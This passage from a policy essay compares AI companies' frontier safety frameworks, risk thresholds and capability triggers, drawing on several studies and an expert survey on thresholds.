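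Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* identifies catastrophic outcomes, then the scenarios that could cause them. It requires stronger safeguards when a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. Stelling and colleagues criticised an earlier version for counting only models that would "uniquely enable" one. The new wording is broader, since a model can contribute substantially even when attackers have alternatives. It would cover, for example, a model that doubled an attack's chance of success, whether from 1 in a million to 2 in a million or from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. Roy's rule would treat those two cases very differently because it depends on the probability of catastrophe, and the attack's chance of success rises by only 1 in a million in the first case but by 1 in 10 in the second.

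Meta's framework is also unusually specific about deployment policies, distinguishing internal use, limited deployment, controlled tests on a small share of users, closed release and open release. Meta promises to update its published assessment if a model moves from closed to open release. A developer applying Roy's rule would need a separate assessment for each policy, including the probability that harm exceeds the threshold.

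OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" suggests Roy's rule and "sufficiently" suggests a limit, but the standard gives no number, so neither reading can be checked. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts California's phrase to cover "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from practice in other high-risk industries. Anthropic had the highest total, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Meta scored 22 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and nearly all the others scored below 10. No company stated its tolerance as a product of severity and probability, and none gave a measurable target for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate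 for attempts to get around them.

The scoring measures what companies wrote, not what they do, and it predates the 2026 versions. Its wording also blurs two rules, because severity multiplied by probability gives an expected harm, not a chance constraint. Under either rule, a number is clearly missing. OpenAI lost marks because it defines severe harm fairly precisely but doesn't state what probability of it would be acceptable.

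### The proposal for risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues started much of the current debate by asking companies to state how much risk they would accept. Their main example is a chance constraint on the harm that AI adds. Under this rule, an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

However, they do not choose between probability and expected harm. They define a risk threshold as either a single figure, such as an expected value, or a set of paired severities and likelihoods, such as an F-N line. They note that regulators seem to use paired values more often for deaths. But one of their arguments fits expected harm better. If companies measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, they can spend more on safety where it prevents more harm. Giving every danger the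 same probability limit does not achieve this if one danger usually kills 100 people and another kills a million.

They call risk thresholds "more principled" than capability thresholds because risk thresholds refer to the harm itself. A model can have an alarming capability and cause little harm if attackers can't access it or society has good defences. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

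Risk thresholds are difficult to apply because someone has to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use them mainly to help set capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

Suppose a regulator allows a model to add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If five groups a year attempt one, the model is allowed to raise each group's chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points. Experts would then set the capability threshold at the test results they judge to imply that much help, and the developer would strengthen its safeguards before a model reached it. If 50 groups make the attempt, the permitted increase per group is a tenth as large, and the threshold should be lower. The people who set the threshold are still uncertain about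 attackers, but they deal with that uncertainty once, before they know how a particular model will perform.

Companies could also collect several estimates and use the lowest. If five teams independently estimate the same probability, and each is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the lowest estimate will typically be about 15 times too low. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having each one estimate a single step of an attack, so that no assessor can easily steer the overall estimate. Combining the separate estimates can still give the wrong overall probability if the steps depend on each other.

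They argue that regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because the public bears the harm and companies have an incentive to tolerate more of it. To choose a level, a regulator could look at the risks people accept in everyday life, copy another industry or weigh costs and benefits. Maritime regulators used aviation to estimate how much benefit justifies one expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, measuring benefit by revenue would miss scientific advances that earn the developer little and would count products that do little good.

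### What experts think

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). 166 experts took part, though not all of them finished.

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
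| Different harms need different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

When asked whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, the experts gave an average answer of exactly 0. They wanted companies to consider probability and severity but did not trust the estimates enough to base decisions on them alone.

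They also favoured a structure like the one in British nuclear regulation, with a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower level below which no more safeguards are needed (0.91). Between these levels, they thought companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90).

People from private companies tended to oppose separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42), while others tended to favour them (0.52). If open weights and a public API have different harm distributions, as most of the evidence suggests, the same capability threshold will allow a different probability of exceeding the harm threshold under each.

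The survey is weak evidence for what the rule should be. Many participants came from a network of policy experts that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking 98 questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. The answers also predate most of the current frameworks and laws.

### The case for capability triggers

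A capability trigger can limit the probability of disaster even when nobody can estimate that probability. The reasoning is the same as for the upper bound that still holds from Perrier's threshold-crossing model, with a capability in place of the critical value. If a kind of harm requires a capability, and careful tests leave only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model has it, the probability of that harm is at most 0.1 per cent. The developer does not need to know the number of attackers or the quality of the defences. An outside tester can repeat the tests, while an expert's guess about terrorists is much harder to reproduce. This is a strong argument for triggers while models are weak, though each trigger covers only one route to disaster.

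Once a model clearly has the capability, the upper bound is close to 1 and no longer useful. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work well enough, and how well they need to work depends on how often people will attack them and how much damage a successful attack would do. For example, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had crossed Anterola and colleagues' cyber threshold by mid-2026. For models like these, crossing the threshold shows that the developer needs safeguards but does not show whether gated access is safe enough.

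The tests are also becoming harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting more difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If testers can no longer say confidently that a capability is absent, capability triggers lose some of their advantage over risk estimates.

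A trigger also doesn't account for scale. If each request carries the same small, independent risk of disaster, a model that serves a billion requests is up to 1,000 times as likely to cause one as an equally capable model that serves a million. Koessler and colleagues also point out that companies may set their thresholds too low, giving up benefits for little gain in safety, if they consider only whether a capability could cause catastrophe and not how likely that is.

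Koessler and colleagues offer a way to use rough probability estimates to inform a release decision without determining it. An estimate above the limit could require the company to run more thorough tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. A false alarm would then take some time and money instead of blocking a useful system. An estimate that is far too low would still allow a dangerous release, so the capability trigger has to remain as a separate check.
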